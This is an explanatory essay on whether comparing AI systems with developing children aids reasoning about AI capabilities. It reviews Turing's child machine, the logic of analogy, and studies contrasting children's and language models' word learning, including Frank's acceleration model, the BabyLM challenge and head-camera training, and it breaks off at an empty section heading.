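# Do comparisons with child development help or mislead reasoning about AI capabilities?

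## What it means to compare an AI system with a child

People often compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems to children, for example by calling a chatbot a toddler or saying which school year a new system seems to have reached. Many of these remarks are only figures of speech, but some are arguments in which the speaker uses a fact about how children develop to form an expectation about an AI system. Such an argument is a developmental analogy. The systems are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can now write prose and computer code and carry out tasks for a user.

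De Kai (2025), in *Why AI today is more toddler than Terminator*, an excerpt from his book *Raising AI*, argued that today's AI is more like a child than the robot in the films. Older AI followed rules that programmers wrote by hand, but current systems learn from examples. De Kai, a computer scientist, concluded that they copy "their elders and peers" and need nurturing as humans do, and he wanted readers to accept a parent's responsibility for them. He also told readers to expect any weakness they spotted in today's models to disappear soon, but he based this on the steady progress of research, which differs from how toddlers outgrow their weaknesses.

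Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving programme from 2017 to 2022, used the comparison to lower expectations. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, the host asked him what kept language models from working together and building a culture of their own. Karpathy answered that they are "still kids", or rather "savant kids", who can pass doctoral-level quizzes but feel to him like kindergarten or elementary school pupils. He implied that such systems could not take over yet. He was uneasy about the reasoning, and remarked that these analogies "work and they shouldn't".

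Jeetu Patel, president of the networking company Cisco, said in March 2026 that AI agents, meaning models that take actions as well as answer questions, are "kind of like teenagers", very intelligent but with "no fear of consequences". SiliconANGLE's *Cisco’s warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported his conclusion that companies must be able to observe and block every action an agent takes. Cisco launched a security framework for agents at the conference where he spoke. In August he explained the comparison in full on a podcast episode, Chain of Thought's *Parenting Your AI Agents for Best Results* (2026). He said that a teenager told only to have fun will get into trouble, while one with clear limits does very well, and he expected the same of agents. Between 2025 and 2026, then, the same technology was compared to a toddler, a schoolchild and a teenager, and each man picked an age that suited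 his advice.

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with some gaps, to complete the phrase "AI is like". They sorted the 11,790 usable answers into twenty groups, first by automatic clustering and then by hand. About 4% of the answers (419) compared AI to a child, the same number as compared it to a mirror. The most common comparisons were to tools and brains, at about 10% each. People aged 18 to 37 gave the child answer more often than older people did, and its share rose over the period, with a correlation of about 0.6 between month and frequency across the twelve months of data. The people who compared AI to a child were mostly thinking of learning and growth. One made a small prediction, writing that AI takes in information and "eventually is able to do those things and create things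 on its ...".

Metaphors can change how people want to deal with a problem. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read about crime as a virus infecting a city leaned towards rehabilitation, while those who read about it as a beast leaned towards punishment. Their own survey questioned each respondent only once, so it cannot show whether comparing AI with a child has a similar effect. In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, the legal researcher Matthijs Maas argued that such metaphors matter to policy. He sorted 55 analogies for AI into five groups, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025). The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises his view that none of the usual terms is strictly right or wrong, but that policymakers should choose among them with care. This view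 suits labels like "tool" or "our creation" better than it suits developmental analogies, which lead to predictions that can be wrong.

### Turing's child machine

The comparison is as old as AI research. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in the journal *Mind*. Most of the paper concerns whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation, but near the end Turing considered how to build one. Programming an adult mind directly looked like an enormous task, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

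Turing's proposal splits the work into a child program and a course of education. He did not expect anyone to find a good child program at the first attempt, so the experimenter should teach one, see how well it learns, then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the program's structure as heredity, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. Education would use rewards and punishments, though he thought the teacher would also need other ways to communicate. He saw limits to the parallel too. For example, the machine would have no legs, so it could not be sent out to fill the coal scuttle. He had already tried to teach one child machine, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

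Turing proposed a way to build a machine. He did not argue that machines will grow up because they resemble children. In his scheme, teaching improves a given machine, and the design improves when the experimenter discards one machine and writes another. Later writers who use the comparison often treat these two kinds of improvement as one.

### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy has four parts: a known case, a new case, features the two share, and a further feature of the known case that the arguer predicts for the new one. For example, a drug lowers blood pressure in rats, and humans share the hormone system it acts on, so the drug will probably lower blood pressure in humans.

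The strength of an analogy depends on the link between the shared features and the predicted one. The philosopher Mary Hesse, who wrote the standard modern treatment in the 1960s, required that this link be causal, or at least plausibly causal, and that the cases not differ in any respect essential to it. The argument about the drug is good because the drug works through the hormone system. The fact that rats and humans both have ears adds nothing to it. One similarity can therefore be enough to support a prediction, even where a long list of causally irrelevant ones would be worthless.

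A five-year-old and a stepladder of the same height are both too short to reach the top shelf. In ten years the child will reach it because she grows, so her present height is no reason to expect the same of the stepladder. In many developmental analogies, the speaker similarly points out that a model and a child fail at the same thing, and predicts that the model will stop failing, without asking what makes the child stop.

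Advice about upbringing raises the same problem. The columnist Elizabeth Spiers wrote in the *New York Times* in 2023 that AI reminded her of her eight-year-old son and needed parenting. *ChatGPT is More Like Google Maps Than a Chimpanzee*, a newsletter essay by someone whose job is to evaluate and steer a language model, answers her. The writer's team had often used the parent-child comparison. But adults can usually work out what a child was thinking because their own minds work in much the same way, and they have no such insight into a neural network. The writer also can't scold or coax the model into behaving, because it lacks whatever makes scolding work on a child, or at least nobody has shown that it has it. The team has to define policies and collect data for instructions that would be common sense to a child.

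Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) goes further and comes close to rejecting all analogies for AI, arguing that AI based on deep learning is fundamentally new and too poorly understood for confident comparisons. This is a fair reason to distrust an analogy that nobody has checked, but a weaker reason not to check it, and researchers can check a good deal by training and testing models.

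### Six claims

"AI is like a child" is too vague to test. People who say it usually mean one or more of six things.

| Claim | What it asserts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process claim | Models learn in the way children do. | "It picks up language from what it hears, like any toddler." |
| Order claim | Abilities appear in models in the order in which they appear in children, simple ones first. | "It can't count reliably yet, so algebra is years away." |
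| Mental-age claim | A model that matches children of some age on one test has the other abilities of that age. | "It passes a puzzle that seven-year-olds pass, so it understands people as well as a seven-year-old." |
| Outgrowing claim | A failure belongs to an early stage and will pass as systems advance. | "It makes mistakes because the technology is young." |
| Method claim | What teaches or raises a child well will do the same for a model. | "Start it on easy books and it will learn faster." |
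| Yardstick claim | A human childhood or school career measures how far AI has come or has to go. | "It finished high school this year, so expect a graduate in four." |

The claims are separate. A model could learn very differently from a child and still acquire abilities in the same order, perhaps because some tasks are harder than others for any learner. A failure can also disappear when the outgrowing claim predicts it will, but for reasons unrelated to growing up. The forecast is then right for the wrong reason, and the next forecast made the same way may be wrong.

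Patel's advice about boundaries is a method claim. De Kai also makes a method claim, and supports it with a process claim about copying one's elders. Karpathy's remark is harder to classify. He measures the models by progress through school when he says that they have not "graduated", but his savant who passes doctoral quizzes is a counterexample to the mental-age claim, because the test result and the apparent age don't match. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has used adolescence to describe humanity as it acquires AI. Each of the ten uses of the comparison below tests one or more of the six claims.

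### How children develop

The most familiar account of child development comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980), who held that every child passes through four stages in a fixed order. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, the infant knows the world by sensing and acting on it, and learns that things still exist when they are out of sight. In the preoperational stage, up to about seven, the child uses words and images as symbols but judges by appearances. If someone spreads out a row of counters, she will say there are now more of them. In the concrete operational stage, up to about eleven, she understands that spreading out the row does not change the number of counters, and she reasons logically about things she can see or handle. In the formal operational stage, she becomes able to reason abstractly and test hypotheses systematically.

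Piaget believed that each stage of development has its own way of thinking, which shapes what the child does in every subject. If he was right, we would learn a good deal about the rest of a child's mind from one well-chosen test, and a claim about mental age would at least be sound for children.

Later psychologists found Piaget's account too neat. Piaget himself knew that a child who understands that spreading out counters doesn't change their number may need several more years to understand that squashing a ball of clay doesn't change its volume, though the logic is the same. In the 1970s James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson repeated the test with counters, but had a "naughty" teddy bear disturb the row as if by accident. Many more children between four and six gave the right answer. Some of those who fail the ordinary version have apparently misjudged what the adult wants, since a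 grown-up who rearranges the counters and asks again seems to be hinting at a new answer. Robert Siegler showed that a child doing sums may count on her fingers for one and remember the answer to the next. Children use several strategies during the same period, and the better ones slowly become more common. Other researchers hold that infants start out with some core knowledge, an early understanding of objects and number that depends little on experience.

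*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) describes the current view among psychologists that paths of development overlap and differ from one domain to another, rather than forming a single fixed sequence. The paper still uses developmental psychology to organize the abilities studied in language models. It sorts them into 14 domains and arranges these in three layers, partly by how early each ability emerges in children, with memory at the bottom and moral reasoning at the top. It explicitly does not claim that models acquire the abilities in that order, and it gives a reason to doubt that they do. Work it cites from 2022 to 2025 found models strong on difficult reasoning tests but unreliable at counting or simple symbol manipulation, a pattern the paper calls ability inversion.

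Children change through learning and through maturation, the growth of the body and brain on a largely inherited timetable. Arnold Gesell and Helen Thompson separated the two in a 1929 experiment with identical twin girls. They gave one twin six weeks of training in climbing stairs, starting when she was 46 weeks old. The other had no training until 53 weeks, but after only two weeks of practice she climbed about as well as her sister, because she had matured in the meantime. Reading, by contrast, does not develop through maturation alone. Most abilities need both maturation and learning, and some take a long time to develop. Performance on difficult planning problems, for example, keeps improving into early adulthood.

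When an adult says that a child will grow out of something, the remark is justified largely because children mature. Language models don't mature, so a model left on a disk for three years will have the same abilities and faults it had on the first day.

### How developers make a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, a program gives the model passages of text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or pieces of words, and the program slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After trillions of these predictions, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training shapes its behaviour with examples of good answers, feedback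 from people or other models, or rewards for solving problems. In most systems, the parameters stay fixed after the developer releases the model, whatever users type.

Scaling means giving a model more parameters and training it on more data with more computation, which tends to improve it. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can test a checkpoint much as a psychologist tests children of a given age. For example, the research group EleutherAI released its Pythia models in 2023 with 154 checkpoints each, so anyone can see when in training an ability appeared.

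The closest parallel in AI to a child's development is the series of checkpoints from one model's training, which show a single system changing step by step. The successive models a company releases are a weaker parallel, because each is usually a new system whose builders chose what to change. They may have made it larger, filtered its data differently or rewarded other behaviour. Even if the company starts from parameters it already has, or trains the new model on an older one's output (a practice known as distillation, which Patel mentions in the Chain of Thought interview), no single learner matures through the series as a child does.

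The claim that successive models will outgrow a fault is therefore a claim about what engineers will do. The fault disappears if they find and remove its cause, or if a change they made for other reasons happens to remove it. It can survive or get worse if they were working on something else or if the new training rewards it. In Turing's proposal, too, an experimenter replaced the machines.

### A test for shared development

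With checkpoints, a researcher can plot how an ability improves over a model's training and compare that curve with one for a child's early years. If the two curves look alike, what can the researcher conclude?

Comparing an AI system with a child does not yet mean much, according to Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. (Foundation models are large pretrained models that developers can adapt to many tasks; language models are the best-known kind.) A model does not have an age or point at pictures, so before plotting any curve, the researcher needs what the paper calls a linking hypothesis, a rule for which measurement on the model corresponds to which behaviour in people. A common one uses how improbable the model calculates a word to be as a stand-in for how long a human reader takes over it. Such rules involve choices, and a close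 fit between model and people under one rule can weaken or vanish under another.

Even with a good linking hypothesis, similar learning curves do not establish that the same mechanism produced them. Two systems can give the same outputs through different internal computations. They can also improve in the same order because of something outside them, such as how often each kind of problem comes up. Shah and colleagues call for an experiment that changes the training data, their order, or the model's design, and tests whether the trajectory changes as the theory of development predicts.

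Suppose a psychologist holds that children learn to count before they learn to add because adding builds on counting, and a model's checkpoints show the same order. A researcher could test whether the model's addition also depends on counting by removing most passages that involve counting from the training text, leaving the sums in, and retraining the model from scratch. If the model then learns to add later or not at all, its addition did depend on counting, which supports the comparison with children. If it learns to add on time, the shared order had another cause, perhaps only that counting is more common in the training text. Either result would apply only to counting and addition in that kind of model, and the claim that models and children learn by the same process would need a similar test for every other ability.

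No psychologist could do this to a child. With models, the main obstacle is expense, so the experiments tend to use small ones, which leaves open whether the largest models would behave the same way.

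## How children and language models learn words

Word learning is a good test of the process claim because researchers can track the same words in children and in models. For children, they mostly rely on parents' reports. The MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory is a checklist of several hundred everyday words on which parents tick the ones their child says. Parents can over- or underestimate, as Fyshe notes in *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* (2025), but averaging many reports gives a clear picture. Psychologists treat the age at which half of children say a word as the age at which children learn it.

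Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, devised an equivalent measure for models. They trained four small language models on books and Wikipedia articles, and tested each about 200 times during training on 611 words from the checklist. They measured surprisal, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that appears in a passage. A word counted as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to its lowest level during training.

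The models' first words included "a", "and", "of" and "she", while children's included "mommy", "ball", "dog" and "woof". Children learned "yum" among their first words, and the models learned it among their last. Chang and Bergen checked which properties of a word predict when a learner learns it.

| Property of the word | Children | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common in what the learner hears or reads | Slightly earlier | Much earlier |
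| Occurs in long sentences | Later | Later, in three of the four models |
| Has many letters | Later | Earlier |
| Refers to something concrete | Earlier | No effect |
| Word class | Nouns first, grammatical words such as "if" last | Nouns and grammatical words after verbs and adjectives in two models, no effect in the other two |

Frequency alone accounted for at least 91% of the variation in when each model learned its words. In children, it accounted for about 1%, and all five properties together accounted for only 43%. Both children and models learn words later when those words appear in long sentences, so this effect in children may come from the statistics of language. Those statistics can't explain why children learn concrete words early, because the models learned from the same kind of statistics and didn't learn concrete words earlier. Chang and Bergen attribute the difference to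 children's experience of objects and people.

The children and the models learned from different material, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The models were trained on written prose, with sentences more than three times as long as those adults use with small children. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) removed much of this difference by training models on transcripts of what 20 families said at home around their young children. They then used the models' surprisal to try to predict when the children would learn each word. The predictions were no better than those based on how often the word came up.

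### The bucket model

Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford University, studied how the pace of word learning changes. His paper, *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), starts from an analogy that earlier researchers had used. Each word has a bucket, and a drop falls into it every time the child hears the word. When the bucket is full, the child knows the word. Harder words have bigger buckets.

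Toddlers' vocabularies grow slowly at first and then very fast, but this could happen even if they don't get better at learning. If most words take a moderate number of exposures to learn, and children hear them at a steady rate, they will learn many words at around the same time. Frank wanted to know whether children also learn more from each exposure as they get older.

His model gives the log-odds that a child says a particular word. The odds are the chance that she says it divided by the chance that she doesn't, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number:

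log-odds = ξ + κ × log(age ÷ 18 months) + log H − δ

Here δ (delta) is the difficulty of the word, or the size of its bucket. ξ (xi) is how efficiently this child learns in general, and H is a constant, the number of hours she is awake in a month. κ (kappa) determines how steeply her odds rise with age. Frank uses age as a measure of experience because children hear speech at a fairly steady rate. He estimates that rate at about 560,000 words a month, and recordings from four earlier studies showed no clear change in it as children grew.

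If kappa is 1, the odds grow in proportion to the number of words the child has heard, so each unit of experience counts the same. If kappa is more than 1, later experience counts for more.

Between 20 and 24 months, a child's age goes up by a factor of 1.2, and so does the total number of words she has heard, from about 11 million to about 13.5 million. With a kappa of 1, her odds of saying any given word also go up 1.2-fold. With a kappa of 10.6, they go up by 1.2 to the power of 10.6, or about 6.9-fold. If she had a 20% chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months, then at 24 months she has a 23% chance with a kappa of 1 and a 63% chance with a kappa of 10.6.

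Frank fitted the model to five sets of parents' reports on 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old. Three sets came from American English, one from Norwegian and one from Japanese, and every child had at least three reports from different ages. Estimates of kappa ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Kappa varied a good deal between children, but in the fitted distributions it was above 1 for 99.5% of them.

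Versions of the model without acceleration did much worse. When Frank fixed kappa at 1, the model predicted that children would learn the checklist words at ages ranging from 5 months to 21 years, but the children in the data learned them before they were about three. He also used earlier reports on 371 Norwegian children to predict each child's next report. With five earlier reports, allowing for acceleration improved the prediction for 92% of the children.

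According to the fitted model, children need far fewer exposures to learn a word as they get older. Frank illustrates this with a toddler who has heard "book" thousands of times before she says it, and a preschooler who hears "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeats it the next day.

### The same measurement on language models

For the comparison, Frank trained copies of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model design from 2019, on transcribed conversations with English-speaking children. The largest training set had 24 million words, roughly as many as a three-year-old has heard. He measured each word's surprisal as Chang and Bergen had done, and calculated how steeply it fell as the amount of text increased. This slope has the same units as kappa.

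A model normally goes through its training text several times, while a child doesn't hear everything said to her again. Frank therefore measured the slope in two ways. He followed single models through their checkpoints, and trained 180 separate models on amounts of text from half a million words to the full 24 million, with ten models for each amount. Kappa was close to 1 either way, with a median of 1.16 across 609 words in the second experiment.

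The difference between children and models remained when Frank fitted the models' curve to the children's data. The median kappa for a word was then between 6.3 and 10.2, depending on the dataset, and rose to between 10.4 and 13.8 once he corrected for the blurring from averaging many children together. He also found values near 1 in Chang and Bergen's four models, so the difference is not limited to GPT-2 or to speech with children.

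He also compared how much children and models gain from more experience. Each time the amount of text doubled, the models lost about a fifth of the error that more text could still remove, whether they started with a little text or a lot. In children, the equivalent figure rose with age. Part of that rise follows automatically from the S-shaped learning curve, but that effect can't raise the figure above 1, whereas the children's figures move towards their own kappas.

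Children's curves are clearly much steeper than the models', but it is less clear that later hearings of a word count for more than earlier ones. Suppose every child learns a word on the fiftieth hearing, every hearing counts the same, and hearings come at random, at a steady average rate. About 7% of children will know the word at the age when they have heard it 40 times on average, and more than 90% will know it at the age when the average is 60. That curve is as steep as one with a kappa of about 12. In Frank's formula, a sharp threshold has the same effect as hearings that count for more over time.

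The fall in the number of exposures is some evidence for bigger drops. But words that children learn late also tend to be rare, and Frank's check that rarity alone doesn't explain the fall relies on the same formula.

The two curves also measure different things. A child either says a word or doesn't, while a model's surprisal can fall by tiny amounts. Treating the two as equivalent is a linking hypothesis of the kind Shah and colleagues discuss, and Frank says that finding good linking hypotheses is a critical goal for further work.

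### Why children might speed up

If children do get more out of each word they hear, it may be because their memory improves and they process speech faster. A child who hears "Can you put the ball in the crate?" and recognises "ball" quickly has a better chance of working out what a crate is.

Frank, Marchman and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, pooled 26 sets of eye-tracking experiments with 2,555 children. In these experiments, a child sees two pictures, such as a ball and a shoe, and hears the name of one, and the experimenter times how soon the child looks at it. Children who were quick at the start of a study went on to learn words faster than the others. If getting quicker speeds up word learning, the children whose reactions improved most should also have had the fastest-growing vocabularies,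 but the researchers found no such link. They say their data may have been too sparse to show one. The study was also observational, so a large vocabulary may make a child quick, or some general ability may produce both.

Another possible reason is that children learn how to learn words. For example, they come to assume that an object has only one name, which psychologists call mutual exclusivity. If a child sees a dog and a strange gadget, and someone says "look at the dax", she will look at the gadget, because the dog already has a name. This assumption appears at around 17 months and gets stronger as vocabulary grows, so its timing is consistent with it helping to speed up word learning.

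*Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 45 small language models trained on speech to young children for mutual exclusivity, the habit of assuming that an object has only one name and that a new word refers to something not yet named. In a typical test, the model read that there is a ball and a cup, then "that is a ball", and then had to continue "this is a". A learner with the habit should now find "ball" less likely than before. In every group of models, "ball" became more likely in 85% to 100% of tests. Parents often repeat themselves when they name things, and the models had learned to expect repetition. However, the models had only text, with no objects to attach names to, and other researchers have found the habit in models that learn from pictures together with speech. The failure may therefore be due more to the lack of visual input than to a limitation of language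 models in general.

Children also use grammar. In "the duck is gorping the rabbit", the two nouns suggest that gorping is something one animal does to another. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) describes how children narrow down verb meanings this way and reports that large language models do too. Children also pay attention to what a speaker is trying to say, and by the age of two they follow people's eyes and pointing fingers to work out which thing a new word refers to.

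Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics mainly emphasises that children learn actively and socially. *Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026) sets out her account and proposes how theories of language learning should be built. In *Brains over Bots* (2025), the institute's news article about the work, she says that AI systems process data but "children really live it". Babies get words together with sights, sounds and things to touch. When they crawl towards a toy, put it in their mouths or point at it, an adult will often talk about it. A child therefore has some control over what she hears next, while a model in pretraining gets the next passage regardless of what it has learned. This fits Chang and Bergen's finding about concrete words. It does not yet explain acceleration, because babies are active and social from the start. For it to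 do so, something about that activity would have to become more useful with age.

Changes in how parents talk are a less likely cause. Frank cites studies in which parents did not closely adjust their speech to the child's level, and giving language models simpler text first has not made them learn better. He also cites a 2009 model by Mitchell and McMurray in which the words a child already knows help her learn new ones. This effect changed the timing of vocabulary growth but could not by itself make it accelerate. "Learning to learn" must therefore involve more than knowing more words.

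Nobody has settled which of these causes matter, and Frank's study was not designed to. He relied on how well a statistical model fit parents' reports and ran no experiment on the children. Toddlers also get better at speaking during these months, so part of the steepness may come from words they already knew but could not yet say.

### Learning a word from the prompt

Frank tested only small models, and large ones can also learn words in another way. If a user puts a new word in the prompt, the text given to the model, with a few examples of its use, the model will often use the word correctly straight away, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and learning curves from pretraining do not measure it. Defenders of the process claim can therefore argue that Frank measured the wrong kind of learning, and that the preschooler in the ibex example should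 be compared with a model reading a prompt.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, tested this ability in Llama-3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. They took four real words and replaced each with a made-up word in four example sentences. The model then had to identify which of the four made-up words belonged in a further sentence. It was correct 71% of the time with sentences from speech to children and 78% with a more varied collection, compared with 25% for guessing. It may have seen some of the sentences in pretraining, and the topic of a sentence is sometimes enough to identify the word. On a harder test, where it had to tell from one example whether a new word was, for instance, a noun or a verb, it was correct 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

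Models can also learn much more than single words from a prompt. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) describes how Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, translated from English into Kalamang, a little-documented language of Indonesia, with a grammar of the language in its prompt. The model scored higher than the human baseline.

Frank replies that this ability typically appears only after a model has read vastly more than any child hears. Wang and colleagues instead trained small models from scratch on about a year's worth of a child's language input, and included thousands of exercises in working out an unfamiliar word from its context. These models scored 72% and 77% on the four-word test, about the same as Llama. So a child-sized amount of text can be enough for a model to learn to pick up new words quickly, provided that its developers make it practise. Ordinary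 pretraining doesn't include such exercises, and children don't need anyone to arrange them.

Models also learn something different from a prompt than people learn from an example. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave five image-reading models a picture of an object with an invented name. They then altered the object step by step and asked whether the name still applied. Thirty adults judged a sample of the same pictures. Changes in shape affected the answers of both models and people more than changes in texture did, but the models still accepted the name for objects that people no longer called by it. In another test, the models often ignored the new name if the object was a familiar one, such as a chair.

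The largest difference is that the preschooler still knows "ibex" the next day and can use it to learn other words, while most systems lose a word learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone, unless the user or some software supplies it again. In-context learning is a good reason not to conclude from Frank's curves that language models learn words slowly. But it doesn't show that they learn as children do, because a model's quick learning is largely separate from its lasting vocabulary, whereas a child's quick learning adds to it.

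A child and a language model can arrive at similar vocabularies by learning in different ways. If we know only that both can use "spoon" and "ibex" correctly, we can't tell how either learned those words or how much more experience either would need to learn the next one.

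## Training models on the amount of data a child receives

Children learn to talk from far less language than models do. Frank gives 30 to 40 million words as a rough upper bound on what a child hears by the age of three, while developers routinely train even openly available models on trillions. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on small amounts of text, cite Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model trained on 1.4 trillion words. That is more than 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

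Some researchers conclude that AI developers should learn from children. In a November 2025 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Laura Schulz, a professor in the department, likened GPT-4's training data to the population of Tokyo and a child's to the people in the room. Josh Tenenbaum, also a professor there, said that a child is the only known learning system that reliably grows into full human intelligence, so understanding how children do it would give AI developers a roadmap.

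The claim that models learn better when trained more like children is a method claim, and engineers can test it. They can train a model on the words a child hears, the things a child sees, or lessons ordered from easy to hard, then check whether it learns better than a similar model trained in the usual way.

Word counts somewhat exaggerate the gap between children and models. A toddler is awake for about 4,000 hours a year, and most of what she takes in is not language. Large models also learn much that no three-year-old knows, such as chemistry and French law. A fairer comparison would count the words a model needs to learn what a child learns.

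### The BabyLM challenge

In the two main tracks of the BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, entrants train a model on at most 100 million or 10 million words. They can use the organisers' text or choose their own. Only part of the organisers' text is what a child would hear. In 2025, transcripts of conversations with young children made up 29% of the 100-million-word set, and the rest came from children's books, film subtitles, Simple English Wikipedia and conversations between adults.

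*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes that year's contest. The organisers limited training to about ten passes through the text, because dozens or hundreds of repetitions would be unlike a child's experience. They also ran a track with pictures and one in which a larger model could teach the entrant's model.

Many of the tests check which of several texts a model gives the highest probability. On BLiMP, the main grammar test, a model should give "the dogs near the gate bark" a higher probability than "the dogs near the gate barks". An entity-tracking test describes someone moving things between boxes and checks whether the model can identify what each box now contains. The organisers also scored how closely the models resembled people, for example whether they gave low probabilities to words that people read slowly, and whether they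 learned words in a similar order to children.

| Track | Scored on | Winner | Main idea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million words | Language tests | Simple Diffusion | Learn by restoring text in which some words are hidden |
| 100 million words | Likeness to people | CLASS-IT | Train further on examples of following instructions |
| 10 million words | Language tests | AMLM-Hard-Decay | Hide the words that the model finds hardest to predict |
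| 10 million words | Likeness to people | MoEP | Divide the model into specialised parts and use only some of them at a time |
| Teacher model | Both | BLM | Reward the model when a larger one likes its stories |

Most of these ideas are ordinary engineering. The most popular approach among entrants was curriculum learning, which presents training material in a planned order, usually from easy to hard, but no winner relied on giving the model easy text first.

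BLM comes closest to imitating how a child is raised. A small model continues a story, and a much larger Llama model scores the result for coherence, readability and creativity. Children also get responses to what they say, though rarely as scores. The Llama model was trained on vastly more text than any parent has read, so the small model benefited indirectly from data that a child never gets. Even so, Charpentier and colleagues say that this kind of teaching does not yet work as well as plain pretraining.

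In the 100-million-word track, no entry beat the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, on the language tests. The best version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0, compared with 58.4 for Simple Diffusion. GPT-BERT learns partly by predicting the next word and partly by filling gaps, using the words on both sides of each gap. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared results from nine papers and found that models trained to fill gaps generally do better on grammar than those that only predict the next word. Filling gaps differs from how a child hears language, because she can't look ahead to words that haven't been said yet.

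The best models that Bazin and colleagues considered chose the grammatical sentence in 81% of BLiMP's pairs after training on 10 million words, and in 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. A model can therefore learn much of ordinary grammar from fewer words than a three-year-old has heard. Models have more trouble with rarer constructions. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, where guessing would give 50%, on a test of the constructions most discussed in debates about how children learn grammar. It did barely better than chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. Children have heard about that many words by the age of five, when their grammar is roughly adult.

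### Whether a child's words make better training text

If a child's input were especially good for learning, models should learn more from it than from the same amount of other text. The evidence is mixed. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the text was conversation with children or Wikipedia. AMLM-Hard-Decay won its prize with no child-directed speech in its training text. In another study, though, training on mostly transcribed speech gave better results than training on Wikipedia.

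*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares small models trained on 10 million words of BabyLM text with models trained on the same amount of text from *Britannica*. The models trained on BabyLM text scored 7 to 8 points higher on grammar but 17 to 22 points lower on entity tracking.

Bazin and colleagues take the lack of a consistent benefit as a sign that models and children learn by different computations. They argue that if a model learned as a child does, making its training more like childhood should make a difference. But they also cite a study of the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia, whose children hear very little speech directed at them and still learn to talk. Child-directed speech may therefore matter less to children than their argument requires.

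One of the strongest entries in the 2026 contest made its training text less like a child's input. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, entered the new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. They had a language model shorten the English text, removing repetitions and fillers such as "uh" and "you know", and then translate it into the other two languages. They also joined short snippets into longer passages. Their model was first in the track when they submitted it, averaging 50.2 on the public tests against 38.9 for the organisers' baseline. About nine points of that eleven-point gain came from preparing the text, and joining the snippets contributed the most.

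Shortening the transcripts helps because every "uh" counts toward the word limit. An "uh" may be useful to a child, since it can warn her that the speaker is about to name something unfamiliar, but it is less useful to a model that receives only the transcript.

### Learning through a child's eyes

Text leaves out most of a child's experience, so several groups have trained models on video from cameras worn on children's heads. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used about 60 hours of video from one child, in which adults talked to him as he played and ate. Their network turned each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the lists more alike when the frame and the utterance had occurred together, and less alike when they had not. If adults often said "ball" when a ball was in view, the list for the word became similar to the lists for frames showing a ball.

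The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and asking it to pick the matching picture from four. It did well with 22 kinds of things from the child's own video and modestly with 64 kinds of objects in pictures from elsewhere. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) reports similar learning in models trained separately on data from three children. These results are good evidence that simple associations between sights and words can teach some nouns without any built-in knowledge of language.

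Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, applied the same idea to 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. They compared ways of training the network's vision component, which turns pictures into numbers. When that component had learned from 1.7 billion internet images, the network picked the right picture for 60 common objects 81.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The network did far worse when the component had learned only from the children's video. Either the network extracts too little from a child's view of the world, or a child starts with a visual system that evolution has already prepared.

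Most of the speech also didn't help the network learn nouns. An AI system judged that only about 10% of utterances referred to something visible at that moment. When Frank and colleagues trained the network on those utterances alone, its score rose to 88.8%. But a child has to find those utterances herself. Children's learning curves were also much steeper than the network's, as they were in Frank's study of word learning from text.

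Copying infants more directly has produced a small gain. Infants can follow an object as a single thing before they know its name. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a network that picks out objects and tracks them from frame to frame before matching them with speech. The network scored 2.6 percentage points higher than Vong's on a test made from the child's own video.

### BabyVLM-V2

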